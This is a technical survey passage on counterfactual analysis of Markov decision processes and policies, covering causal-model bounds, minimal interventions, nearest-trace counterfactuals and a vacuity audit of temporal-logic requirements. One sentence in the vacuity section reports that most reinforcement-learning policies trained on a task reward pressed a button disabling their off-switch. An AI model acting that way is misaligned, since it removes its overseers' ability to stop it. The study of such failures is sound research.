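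| Task | Trained network succeeds with probability ≥ 0.9 | Weak network would have succeeded with probability ≥ 0.9 | Switching would have raised the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | true (75) | false (25, 25) | false (50, 75) |
| DoorKey | true (125) | false (25, 25) | false (50, 50) |
| GoToDoor | true (125) | false (25, 25) | false (50, 100) |
| Fetch | true (75) | false (25, 50) | false (75, 75) |

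No verdict took more than 125 samples, and Kazemi and Paoletti conclude that the procedure is very efficient. That is true for these policies, but a network with four runs' worth of training is easy to reject. The sequential test stops early when p is far from the threshold, so the low counts mostly reflect how different the two networks are. Two competently trained networks with success probabilities of 0.91 and 0.89 would be a much harder test, and a more realistic one for an engineer deciding whether to replace a policy.

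The weak network did better in one case, Fetch with the later switch, where the test had not stopped after 25 replays. Nine failures would have stopped it, so the weak network must have succeeded in at least 17 of the 25. The trained network may already have brought the agent close to the object before the switch.

The sample counts also leave the actual error rates uncertain. They are all multiples of 25, probably because the program checked the limits only after every 25 samples. That does not explain the last column, where the stated settings are δ = 0.02, α = 0.01 and β = 0.2. With these settings, the t-test needs about 110 pairs to declare a formula false, however large the difference between the policies, but the table lists between 50 and 100. If the program had exchanged α and β, the minimum would be 40. The exchange would also fit the first column, where no network passed after 50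 samples, because acceptance would take 63 straight successes instead of 36. It would lower the limit on the probability of wrongly declaring a formula true from 20% to 5% in the first two columns and 1% in the last. For the last column, the program may instead have used a different sequential test, which Kazemi and Paoletti mention as an option for this kind of formula. The verdicts are plausible either way, given how little training the weak network had.

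The experiment also reverses the usual purpose of a counterfactual, which is to start from a failure and ask whether a better policy would have prevented it. Here the observed runs come from a network that nearly always succeeds, and the question is whether a much worse network would have done as well.

It is also unclear how much the causal model contributed to these results. The Gumbel-max model affects a replay only if the outcomes of moves are uncertain, and Kazemi and Paoletti give the probability of a random move for the 4 × 4 grid but not for the MiniGrid tasks. If the agent's moves never fail, a recorded run contains no information about noise in the transitions, and a replay is the same as simulating the weak network from the same starting position.

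## Bounds that hold for every compatible causal model

A PCFTL verdict about a recorded run depends on the Gumbel-max model, and transition data cannot show whether that model is right. One alternative is to report the lowest and highest counterfactual probability across all SCMs that reproduce the MDP's probabilities. An engineer can then rely on any conclusion that holds throughout the range.

### One step of the light switch

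In the second step of the light-switch run, the light was on, the policy chose Nop, and the light went off, an outcome with probability 0.1. In a fresh attempt, Switch turns the light off with probability 0.9. An SCM applies the same noise to both actions, so it also determines how often their outcomes coincide. Let q be the probability of noise under which both actions turn the light off. The MDP fixes the totals in this table, and q then fixes every other entry:

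| | Switch turns the light off | Switch leaves it on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nop turns the light off | q | 0.1 − q | 0.1 |
| Nop leaves it on | 0.9 − q | q | 0.9 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

Such a table is a *coupling* of the two outcomes, and every q from 0 to 0.1 gives a valid one. Given that the light went off under Nop, the probability that it would have gone off under Switch is q/0.1, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

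Both extremes have a plausible mechanism. Suppose that in a tenth of all steps the power fails, so the light is off whatever the policy chose, and in another tenth a relay jams, so the light is on whatever the policy chose. Then q is 0.1, and the light would certainly have been off under Switch too. Now suppose instead that the only fault is that the controller confuses the two commands in a tenth of all steps. The light went off after Nop because the controller carried out Switch. Had the policy chosen Switch, the controller would have carried out Nop and the light would have stayed on, so q is 0.

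Both mechanisms give the light switch the same transition probabilities. Counterfactual stability requires q = 0.1, which gives the answer 1 and rules out the confused controller by assumption.

In 2021, Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues responded to this freedom by training the mechanism for a particular purpose, but this still leaves the engineer with a single model. In *Bounding Counterfactuals in Hidden Markov Models and Beyond*, Haugh and Singal (2023) instead computed bounds by solving an optimisation problem with counterfactual stability as a constraint. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) derived formulas that give such bounds for MDPs without optimisation.

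### Searching all causal models at once

The noise in an SCM can take infinitely many values, as it does in the Gumbel-max model. But two noise values are interchangeable if they lead to the same next state for every state and action. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2022) used this idea in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* to define *canonical SCMs*, whose noise has finitely many values. In an MDP, each value stands for a list that gives one next state for every state-action pair. Choosing an SCM then means choosing a probability for each list.

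The search for the lowest or highest counterfactual probability becomes a linear program:

- The unknowns are the probabilities of the lists.
- For every state s, action a and next state s′, the lists that send (s, a) to s′ must have a total probability of δ(s, a)(s′).
- The quantity to minimise or maximise is the total probability of the lists that agree with the observed transition and also give the outcome of interest under the alternative action. Dividing it by the probability of the observed transition gives the counterfactual probability.

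With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|^(|S||A|) lists. The light switch has 2⁴, or 16. A 4 × 4 grid with four actions has 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷, so its program is too large to solve directly.

Lally and colleagues avoid it because the observation concerns only one state and action. For each alternative, only the coupling between its outcome and the outcome of the observed action matters. They prove that couplings chosen separately for all the alternatives always fit together into one SCM. This holds because one can draw the outcome of the observed action first, and then draw each alternative's outcome from its own coupling with that outcome.

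### Formulas for the bounds

Let p be the probability that the observed action had of leading to the observed next state. Let r be the probability of some outcome under an alternative action. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

lowest = max(0, (r − (1 − p)) / p)
highest = min(1, r / p)

The noise compatible with the observation has probability p, and the noise that gives the outcome under the alternative has probability r. The probability of their overlap is at most the smaller of p and r. It is at least r − (1 − p), because only 1 − p of the noise is incompatible with the observation. Li and Pearl (2024) had found equivalent bounds for categorical variables in general, in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*.

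The width of the range depends on how likely the observed outcome was. If r is 0.5 and the observed outcome had probability 0.95, the counterfactual probability lies between 0.47 and 0.53. If the observed outcome had probability 0.1, the range is 0 to 1 for every r from 0.1 to 0.9. People usually ask counterfactual questions after something unlikely has gone wrong, which is when the range is often too wide to be useful. Wide ranges also compound over several steps.

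Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. The other, which they call *counterfactual monotonicity*, has two parts:

- The next state that occurred is at least as likely in the replay as in a fresh attempt.
- A next state that the observed action could have reached, but did not, is at most as likely in the replay as in a fresh attempt.

Despite the name, this is not the older monotonicity assumption about beneficial drugs.

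If the replay repeats the observed action in the observed state, the observed next state has probability 1. If the alternative shares no possible next state with the observed action, neither assumption applies and the two formulas above still hold. In every other case, the bounds are as follows, where r(s) is the probability of next state s under the alternative and o is the observed next state.

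| Next state in the replay | Highest probability | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|
| The observed next state o | min(1, r(o)/p) | r(o), or what the other states' highest values leave over, if that is more |
| A state that stability rules out | 0 | 0 |
| Any other state s that the observed action could have reached | r(s) | what the other states' highest values leave over, or 0 |
| A state s that the observed action could not have reached | min(1 − r(o), r(s)/p) | what the other states' highest values leave over, or 0 |

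### A worked example

Lally and colleagues give an example with three states. The observed action leads from s0 back to s0 with probability 0.1, to s1 with probability 0.5 and to s2 with probability 0.4. The run stayed in s0. The alternative action has probabilities 0.08, 0.1 and 0.82 for the same three states.

The highest probability of s0 in the replay is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. Stability rules out s1, because the alternative multiplies the probability of s1 by 0.2 and that of s0 by 0.8. The highest probability of s2 is 0.82, its value in a fresh attempt. Since the probabilities of s0 and s2 must sum to 1, s0 has a probability of at least 0.18 and s2 at least 0.2. The table shows what each assumption contributes, with the Gumbel-max values for comparison.

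| Next state | Fresh attempt | No assumptions | Stability | Stability and monotonicity | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (observed) | 0.08 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.18 to 0.8 | 0.62 |
| s1 | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | 0.82 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.82 | 0.38 |

The same formulas apply to the robot that tried to go south and slipped onto the hazard. In a fresh attempt, going east leads to the hazard with probability 0.6. With both assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between 0.6 and 1, and the Gumbel-max value of 0.94 is near the top of this range. Stability alone leaves the full range from 0 to 1, because it compares how the two actions change the probability of each outcome, and going south could not have left the robot in s0.

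### How much the assumptions decide

In the robot's case, the range depends entirely on the monotonicity assumption, which may be wrong. If a wheel lost its grip, and the same fault would have left the robot stuck in s0, the true counterfactual probability of the hazard is 0, well outside the range. Monotonicity also excludes the confused controller of the light switch.

Lally and colleagues defend the assumption with an example where the Gumbel-max model gives an odd result. The action taken leads to states A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the run goes to B. The alternative leads to A with probability 0.4 and to C with 0.6. Since A and C were equally likely under the action taken and neither occurred, the observation seems to give no reason to favour either. The Gumbel-max model nevertheless changes their probabilities under the alternative to 0.35 and 0.65. Under monotonicity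 neither probability may rise, and since they add up to 1, neither can fall, so they stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

That answer is reasonable, but it comes entirely from assuming monotonicity. With stability alone, both probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1. The example also shows that the Gumbel-max model can violate monotonicity, so the bounds with both assumptions do not always include its answers, even though it reproduces the MDP perfectly. An engineer who doubts either assumption for a particular system can drop it, since Lally and colleagues also give formulas for stability alone and for no assumptions.

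### Choosing a policy for the worst case

Computing the bounds for every state, action and time step of a recorded run gives a counterfactual interval MDP, which has a lower and an upper bound in place of each transition probability. Lally and colleagues use pessimistic value iteration to find a policy that does well under every causal model the interval MDP covers. The method works backwards from the last step and assumes the worst probabilities within the bounds. If the state s0 in the worked example is worth 0 and s2 is worth 1, the worst case gives s0 its highest probability, 0.8, so the alternative action is worth 0.2. Under the most favourable causal model it would be worth 0.82.

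Lally and colleagues prove that, if the MDP's own probabilities are exact, every choice open to the opponent corresponds to a valid SCM, so the worst case could be true. However, the opponent may use a different mechanism at each time step. If the same mechanism operates throughout a run, as it would in most physical systems, the guarantee still holds but can be too pessimistic.

The experiments used five models. Two are versions of a 4 × 4 grid with a goal in one corner and a fire in the middle. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 in one version and 0.4 in the other, and otherwise in a random direction. The other three models are a frozen lake with holes, the sepsis simulator, and an aircraft that must avoid another. For each of 100 recorded runs, Lally and colleagues computed a robust policy and the best policy under the Gumbel-max model. They then found each policy's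 lowest expected reward within the bounds. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Robust policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 0.9 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, 0.4 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy cannot score lower in this comparison, because it maximises the quantity in the table. The experiment shows the size of the gap, which is modest on the reliable grid and large for sepsis. It doesn't show that the Gumbel-max policy would do worse under the true causal model. When Lally and colleagues sampled causal models at random and replayed one sepsis run that had ended in disaster, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average than the robust policy, although neither reliably improved on the recorded run.

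Robustness also makes a policy cautious. On the less reliable grid, the robust policy kept to the recorded actions whenever it could not guarantee a higher reward, because repeating them has a certain result, whereas each departure gives the opponent some freedom.

The average width of the bounds was 0.08 on the reliable grid and 0.55 on the other grid. Without the two assumptions, the widths were 0.10 and 0.65. Because the differences are so small, Lally and colleagues conclude that the assumptions do not exclude too many causal models. But an average over whole runs gives little weight to the rare surprising steps, where the assumptions matter most. It also omits transitions with an upper bound of 0, so it may not count those that stability rules out.

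Because the bounds come from formulas, constructing the interval model was 4 to 250 times as fast as sampling the Gumbel-max model. In later experiments on 32 processor threads, the two methods were about equally fast on the small models, but the aircraft model took 10 seconds with the formulas and 293 seconds with Gumbel-max sampling.

### When the MDP itself is an estimate

All these bounds assume that the MDP's transition probabilities are exact, but in practice those probabilities are often estimated from a limited number of recorded runs. In October 2026, Lally and colleagues extended the method to interval MDPs, so that its bounds allow for both an unknown MDP and an unknown causal model.

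They count how often each action led to each next state and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition probability. To make all the intervals correct at once with probability 1 − α, they divide α evenly among the transitions that involve chance. If α is 0.1 and there are 200 such transitions, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.95%. Larger models therefore have wider intervals for the same amount of data.

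This requires knowing in advance which transitions are possible. Lally and colleagues also assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01 in most models and at least 0.0001 in the sepsis model, because the formulas divide by the probability of the observed transition. If the possible transitions are unknown, one could infer them from data given a lower bound on all non-zero probabilities. Akshay and colleagues needed the same kind of knowledge to certify a policy from samples.

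The bounds can be extended to intervals of transition probabilities by finding the lowest and highest values of each counterfactual probability across all MDPs within those intervals. Suppose the robot's chance of slipping from s0 to s1 when going south is between 0.08 and 0.12, and its chance of reaching s1 by going east is between 0.55 and 0.65. The counterfactual probability of the hazard then lies between 0.55 and 1, instead of between 0.6 and 1.

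The upper bounds are always tight, meaning that some MDP and some causal model attain them. Most of the lower bounds are also tight. The exceptions arise when a lower bound is the probability left over after all the other outcomes take their highest values, because there may be no single MDP in which they all do so at once.

For example, suppose a patient became stable after a treatment that makes patients stable with probability 0.5, better with probability 0.25 and worse with probability 0.25. Under another treatment, "stable" and "worse" each have a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and "better" between 0.45 and 0.6. In the replay, the highest probabilities of "stable" and "worse" are 0.6 and 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for "better". But "stable" and "worse" can both reach those values only if each has probability 0.3 under the new treatment. That would leave "better" with 0.4, below its minimum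 of 0.45, so the true lower bound for "better" in the replay is higher, at 0.15.

The simple formula gives 0.1, which is conservative but valid. Finding the tight value requires solving a small optimisation problem for each such transition. On the sepsis model, this raised the running time from 141 seconds to about 1,430. It changed at most 4.4% of the bounds in any model and had little effect on the resulting policies, so Lally and colleagues recommend the conservative version.

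The interval model is also conservative in another way. The probability of the observed transition appears in the formulas for all the alternatives, but each bound may use a different value for it. The opponent in pessimistic value iteration can therefore combine probabilities that no single MDP and causal model would produce together, which could not happen with an exact MDP.

If the intervals contain the true MDP with probability at least 1 − α, the counterfactual bounds also contain the true counterfactual MDP with probability at least 1 − α. The same confidence level covers the replays of any number of runs together, because all their bounds hold whenever the intervals contain the true MDP. It accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the real system violates stability or monotonicity.

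### What more data can and cannot narrow

To test the bounds, Lally and colleagues took 100 runs of a poor policy on the reliable grid and replayed them under an optimal policy, whose true expected reward is 333. They estimated the MDP from different numbers of simulated paths. The table gives the average bounds on the optimal policy's reward in the replays.

| Data | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
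| 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 |
| Exact MDP | 249 | 387 |

The true value is inside every range. The width of the range falls from 215 with 10,000 paths to 148 with a million, but it is still 138 with the exact MDP. That remaining width comes from differences among the compatible causal models, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce.

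Like the averaging check on the PCFTL sampler, this test covers the calculation but not the causal assumptions. The bounds would contain 333 even if the real mechanism violated monotonicity.

Estimating the MDP from 100,000 paths barely lowered the robust policies' worst-case value on the frozen lake, where finding a frisbee earns 100 and falling into a hole loses 100. The value was 34.6, compared with 34.7 for policies computed from the exact MDP. Policies that allowed for uncertain probabilities but assumed the Gumbel-max model had a worst-case value of −4.80. On the aircraft model, the worst-case values were −24.6 for the robust policies, −11.1 for policies computed from the exact MDP, and −78.3 for those that assumed the Gumbel-max model.

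This is a lot of data for such small models, since the frozen lake and the grids have 16 squares each. Intervals estimated from the patient records behind Gross's sepsis model would be much wider.

### The fewest changes that guarantee a better result

A policy that changes every action of a failed run may improve the result, but it doesn't tell an engineer which decisions mattered. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez raised this problem for MDPs in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021). They assumed the Gumbel-max model and looked for the best alternative that changes at most k of the recorded actions.

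Lally and colleagues ask for the smallest k that is enough under every MDP and causal model within the bounds. The engineer chooses a target reward λ that the recorded run did not reach. A *minimal robust counterfactual intervention* is a policy whose expected reward in the replay is at least λ in the worst case, and which changes as few actions as possible. One finds it as follows:

1. Construct the counterfactual interval MDP for the recorded run.
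2. Add to each state a counter for the number of changes still available.
3. Work backwards from the last step, choosing the action with the best worst-case reward for each state, time and counter value. An action that differs from the one recorded at that time uses up a change. When none are left, only the recorded action is available.
4. Take the smallest starting value of the counter for which the worst-case reward reaches λ.

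A "change" here is an action that differs from the one recorded at the same time step, even if the replay is by then in a different state. An agent with no changes left repeats the rest of the recorded actions, including ones that the original policy would never have chosen from the new state. In a PCFTL formula, by contrast, the new policy chooses each action based on the state the replay has reached.

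One recorded run on the grid ended in the fire. If the policy can change only one action, it changes the second action and moves back towards the start. Most replays then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. If it can change two, it changes the action that led into the fire, and over 60% of replays reach the goal. These results are for a causal model chosen to be as unfavourable as possible.

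The number of changes therefore depends on what counts as a better result. The best pair of changes also did not include the best single change. An engineer who allowed only one change might blame the second action of the run, but a policy with two changes does better by correcting the step into the fire.

The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed, especially on the reliable grid and the aircraft model. Under it, one different action can appear to be enough when other causal models within the bounds require two. The conservative bounds sometimes give more changes than necessary.

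One can also reverse the method for a successful run and look for the fewest changes to the actions that would have kept the reward below λ under every model within the bounds. The changed actions are the ones the success depended on. Lally and colleagues compare both versions to actual causation, which identifies a minimal set of responsible actions when the causal model and the noise are known.

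### From rewards to temporal logic

The guarantee covers the expected reward, so an individual replay can still end badly. For a requirement such as reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard, one can define the reward so that its expected value is the probability of success. Lally and colleagues leave more complex temporal-logic requirements to future work, where they propose combining the counterfactual interval MDP with a reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress through the requirement. They also leave to future work the case where a hidden variable influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes.

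The bounds are already enough to check a requirement about a single step. Let I be the policy that sends the slipped robot east. The PCFTL formula I@1.P≥0.5(X hazard) is true throughout the range from 0.6 to 1, so it holds in every causal model that satisfies both assumptions. With a threshold of 0.9, the formula is true in some of these models and false in others. A model checker that used the Gumbel-max model would return "true", whereas one that used the bounds would have to leave the formula undecided.

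## Counterfactuals as the smallest change to a run or a policy

The replays and bounds described above keep the noise of the observed run and change the actions. In an older tradition, counterfactuals are the alternatives that differ least from what happened. Finding them requires a measure of distance instead of noise and a causal mechanism.

### Nearest worlds and actual causes

A trace is the sequence of labels along a run. In one short trace, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's rock hits it, and the bottle shatters. Billy's aim is just as good, but his rock arrives too late.

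The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. On this account, one event causes another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. Suzy's throw fails this test because, in the most similar world where she doesn't throw, Billy's rock breaks the bottle.

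Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation handles this case. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) reviews a version in which X is an actual cause of an effect if both occurred, if changing X would have removed the effect while some other variables stayed at their actual values, and if no smaller part of X would be enough. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. The same argument fails for Billy's throw because it would require Suzy's rock to miss, and it actually hit.

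Halpern and Pass show that the definition also works without structural equations, given some account of counterfactuals. The choice of account matters when randomness is involved. An intervention in an SCM leaves everything upstream of the changed variable as it was, including the noise. In a nearest world, the background conditions may differ too, which philosophers call backtracking.

### Infinite traces with no closest alternative

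*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) applies Lewis's account to infinite traces, such as the counterexamples that model checkers return. In the paper's example, an elevator serves three floors. On the observed trace, it goes up from the bottom floor and down from the middle floor, forever. Trace A is at least as close to the observed trace as trace B if B contains every change that A makes to the observed actions.

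Sometimes no trace that meets a counterfactual's condition is closest to the observed one. An example is the claim "if the elevator had only moved down from some point on, it would have ended up staying at the bottom". One trace that meets the condition moves down from the start. Following the observed trace for one round trip before only moving down takes fewer changes, waiting for two round trips takes fewer still, and so on without end. Lewis's definition covers this case because it requires only that there be some trace that meets the condition, such that every equally close or closer trace that meets the condition also has the consequence. The elevator ends up staying at the bottom in all these traces, so the claim is true.

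Another problem is that many traces are not comparable in how close they are to the actual one. For example, "if the elevator had moved up twice in a row, it would have been at the top after two steps" should be false, because the two upward moves could have come later. But changing an early action and changing a late one are different changes, neither of which contains the other, so Lewis's definition accepts the claim based on the early change alone. Finkbeiner and Siber add an operator, "universal would", that requires the consequence to hold along every chain of ever closer traces.

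Their logic combines these operators with an extension of LTL that can count, for example to express that the elevator is at the bottom at some odd step. To check a formula on a trace, one proceeds as follows:

1. Write the trace as a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever.
2. Describe the possible traces by a temporal formula, such as the rules of the elevator.
3. Write the distance as a formula that relates three traces: the observed one and the two under comparison.
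4. Replace each counterfactual operator by its definition, which says "there is a trace" and "for all traces".
5. Give the result to a model-checking algorithm for hyperproperties, with the observed trace fixed.

This always gives an answer, but the worst-case running time grows extremely fast with the number of switches between "there is" and "for all". Finkbeiner and Siber did not implement it and suggest starting with plain LTL, which has efficient tools.

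Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, distinguish the nearest trace without the effect from a sufficient reason, which is a set of events that guarantees the effect. In the broken-bottle example, either throw is a sufficient reason, although only Suzy's is an actual cause. In another example, an arbiter grants every request from user 1 and ignores user 2 once user 1 has made a request. If both users make requests at every step, user 1's first request is a sufficient reason why user 2 never gets a grant. Preventing user 1 from ever getting a grant requires removing infinitely many requests. Verifying either kind of explanation is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as LTL model checking, and a prototype exists.

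### What a trace leaves out

Finkbeiner and Siber do not use concrete causal models, so the result depends on which traces the engineer's formula allows. If the formula allows every sequence of labels, one can delete "hazard" from the trace of the robot that slipped and keep the square s1. The robot has no such run, because s1 is the hazard. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) points out that an earlier method flips labels on a counterexample, which amounts to changing the system.

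Allowing only traces that the model can produce rules out impossible alternatives. The nearest remaining alternative may still depend on a very unlikely event, because traces don't include probabilities.

Lewis's test also gives the wrong answer when one cause has two effects, because the earlier effect counts as a cause of the later one, as Finkbeiner and Siber acknowledge. In the warning-lamp model, the lamp stays dark only when there is no fault, so the nearest run with a dark lamp has no crash, and the lamp appears to cause crashes. Finkbeiner and Siber can avoid this by giving each variable a switch that overrides its equation, and measuring distance by the switches used. In the nearest run with a dark lamp, only the lamp is then overridden, and the fault remains. With this construction their logic reproduces Halpern's actual causes for yes-or-no variables, but building the switches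 requires causal equations, which the trace doesn't contain.

### Distances between runs and between policies

Parreaux and colleagues use models without probabilities and compare only runs that the system can produce. A set of states C is a cause of reaching a bad state on a given run if some run avoids C and all the nearest runs that avoid C also avoid the bad state.

In one example, a highway runs north past exits A, B and C into a town, and a highway out of town heads east. A driver takes exit B, goes straight through the town, and gets stuck on access road B. The trace is north, north, then east forever. Taking exit A or C instead and driving straight on would change one label in the trace and lead to a different access road. Taking exit B was therefore a cause of getting stuck, even though a driver who took another exit and turned in town could also have ended up on access road B.

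The result depends on the distance. Parreaux and colleagues consider three:

- The **prefix distance** makes runs closer the longer they agree from the start.
- The **Hamming distance** counts the steps at which the labels differ.
- The **Levenshtein distance** counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one trace into the other.

Suppose a run with labels a, b, c, d passes through a candidate cause and ends badly. Two other runs avoid the candidate, and both diverge from the observed run at the first step. One has the same four labels and ends well, while the other has labels a, b, a, d and ends badly. If the prefix distance compares states, the two runs are equally close to the observed one, and because one of them still ends badly, the candidate is not a cause. The Hamming distance counts the positions where labels differ, so only the run that ends well is closest, and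 the candidate is a cause. Parreaux and colleagues leave open which distance gives sensible causes in practice.

Checking a candidate takes polynomial time for all three. For the Hamming distance, the check deletes the candidate states and gives each remaining state a weight of 1 if its label differs from the observed label at that step, and 0 otherwise. The candidate is a cause if the minimum total weight of a route to a bad state is greater than the minimum for a route to any end state.

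The same idea applies to policies in two-player games, where an opponent takes the place of chance. A policy wins if it succeeds whatever the opponent does. For a losing policy, an *explanation* is a set of states such that changing the decision in exactly those states can produce a winning policy. One can compute an explanation from a cause in polynomial time, but it may include states where no change is needed. Finding the smallest explanation is harder. For a player trying to reach a target, deciding whether changing k decisions is enough to win is NP-complete, although finding some winning policy takes polynomial time.

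### The nearest policy in an MDP

Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues brought probabilities into the search in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (2025). Given a policy that reaches a bad state with probability above a limit γ, they look for the nearest policy that keeps that probability within the limit.

Their example is a client applying for a loan. With probability 0.05 the client makes a mistake in the form and eventually gives up. Otherwise the bank grants half of the applications and returns the rest for rework. The client then quits with probability 0.7 or resubmits with probability 0.3, and the bank rejects a fifth of resubmissions. The probability of ending without a loan is

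0.05 + 0.95 · 0.5 · (0.7 + 0.3 · 0.2) = 0.411

When the probability of rejection is limited to 0.2, the nearest policy changes only the decision after a returned application. The client now resubmits with probability 0.86, which lowers the probability of rejection to 0.198.

The change in one state is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new action probabilities, here 0.56. From these changes, Kobialka and colleagues build three distances:

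| Distance | What it measures | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| d₀ | number of states with a changed decision | 1 |
| d₁ | average change | 0.14 over the client's four decisions |
| d∞ | largest change in any state | 0.56 |

The engineer minimises a weighted sum of the three. The weights matter because spreading the change over several decisions could reduce the largest change to about 0.51 but would raise d₀.

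To compute the nearest policy, let σ′(s, a) be the unknown probability that it chooses action a in state s, and x(s) the unknown probability of reaching the bad state from s. Outside the bad state, and wherever a run can still reach it, the constraints include

x(s) = Σₐ σ′(s, a) · Σₛ′ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′)

and x(s₀) ≤ γ for the initial state s₀. When the policy is fixed, these are the linear equations of ordinary model checking. Here the constraints multiply one unknown by another, so the problem is quadratic and not convex. A further variable for each state, either 0 or 1, records whether its decision has changed. Kobialka and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but a lack of convexity does not prove this by itself.

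In tests on four real-world datasets, the method produced counterfactual policies for MDPs with thousands of states and tens of thousands of transitions. It can also generate several policies, each close to the original but far from those already found, so that a client has a choice.

An engineer can learn only a limited amount about a neural network from this, for two reasons. "Resubmit with probability 0.86" makes sense for a population of clients, but a deterministic network always makes the same decision in a given state, so a change to that decision has to be complete. The distances also ignore how often the policy visits each state, so changing a decision that comes up in every run adds as much to the distance as changing one that almost never does.

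When no policy is good enough, *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) looks for the smallest change to the task. In one delivery problem without chance events, the driver starts at a coffee shop and cannot reach the truck at the depot. Moving the driver's starting point to the depot makes the problem solvable. Finding such a change is often no harder, in computational complexity, than finding a plan.

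### Explainability as a requirement

Counterfactuals can also be part of the specification. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) adds an operator for what an agent knows, and uses it to require that people affected by a system can find out why it made its decision. For instance, whenever an applicant gets no job offer, there must be two attribute values such that the applicant knows they might have got the offer if they had applied with those two values.

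They compare two versions of a hiring system. In each round, a recruiter picks a preferred job profile and gender, the applicant picks the attributes to apply with, and a match leads to an offer. One version reveals the recruiter's preferences afterwards, and the other keeps them secret. Applicants have the same chance of an offer in both, but only the first version meets the requirement. When the preferences are secret, any pair of attributes that would have worked in one round would have failed in another round that looks identical to the applicant.

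Under a weaker requirement, applicants need only know that some pair would have worked. Another requirement also allows explanations that applicants cannot act on, such as the recruiter having a different preference. These requirements are hyperproperties because what an agent knows depends on all the runs that look the same to it. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that model checking is decidable for finite systems. The logic has no probabilities, so it can represent a random event only as something that may or may not happen.

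### Success that owes nothing to the formula

A policy can satisfy a requirement without ever facing the situation the requirement is about. In September 2026, Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, proposed an audit for this, based on a small change to the formula. The main example is a frozen lake with the requirement

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

The last clause means that whenever the agent enters an activation square, it must later visit a reset square. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without falling into a hole. One passes through the activation square and then the reset square, and the other avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward.

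The audit checks whether each path would still satisfy the formula if a reset were impossible, which would change the last clause to G ¬act. The path that avoids the activation square still passes, so its success did not depend on a reset, while the other path fails. A policy's *vacuity* is the share of its successful runs that still pass this check. Bacchiani also computes the lowest vacuity that any comparably successful policy can achieve. On the frozen lake this is 0, so the map does not force an agent to avoid the activation square.

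Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, a reward given at the end for satisfying the formula, and a shaped reward that also tracks progress towards satisfying it. With the end reward, 44 of the 50 policies had more vacuity than comparable policies, and the average difference was 0.24. The shaped reward produced 0.17 less vacuity. For the task reward, the difference was not distinguishable from zero.

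In other environments, policies succeeded or failed for different reasons. In a taxi task, every policy avoided the condition that would have required a maintenance visit. In a task with a button that disables the agent's off-switch, 47 of 50 policies trained on the task reward pressed the button, and none of those trained on the formula did. On a 9 × 9 grid with bombs, the shaped reward led to a satisfying policy in all 28 runs, and the other two rewards never did. The shaped reward and the end reward have the same optimal policies, so the difference in their results reflects how easily the learner finds such a policy.

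Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the policies can give a misleading answer about whether the clause influenced training. A policy that satisfies the original formula with probability 1 also satisfies the weaker one with probability 1, so it is optimal for both. When such a policy exists, the trained policies may differ only because the learner happened to find different optimal policies. Among 4,526 parts of 173 published formulas, only 631 passed even the basic checks for such an experiment.

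As a control, Bacchiani trained policies on two incompatible requirements, one to visit the activation square and one to avoid it. The policies behaved clearly differently, but this was almost certain to happen, so the control shows that the measurement works, not that it would detect a subtle influence. All the policies were trained with tabular learning in small environments, where exact calculation is possible.

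### The robot that slipped, once more

The robot on the grid tried to go south from s0 and slipped onto the hazard at s1. The methods give different answers about this run:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which run without the hazard is nearest, counting changed actions? | The robot goes south and does not slip |
| Would going east have led to the hazard, by the nearest run? | It might have, if distance counts actions; it would have, if distance counts squares |
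| Which policy is nearest that fails with probability at most 0.1? | The current one |
| Would going east have led to the hazard, with the same noise? | With probability 0.94 in the Gumbel-max model, and between 0.6 and 1 within the bounds |

The first answer changes no action and attributes the outcome to bad luck. The second depends on the distance because going east can lead either to s1 or back to s0. Both runs change one action, but only the run to s1 visits the same squares as the observed run. The choice of distance therefore plays a role similar to that of the SCM in a replay. However, an engineer can choose a distance to suit the purpose, whereas an SCM is a claim about how the robot works and may be false.

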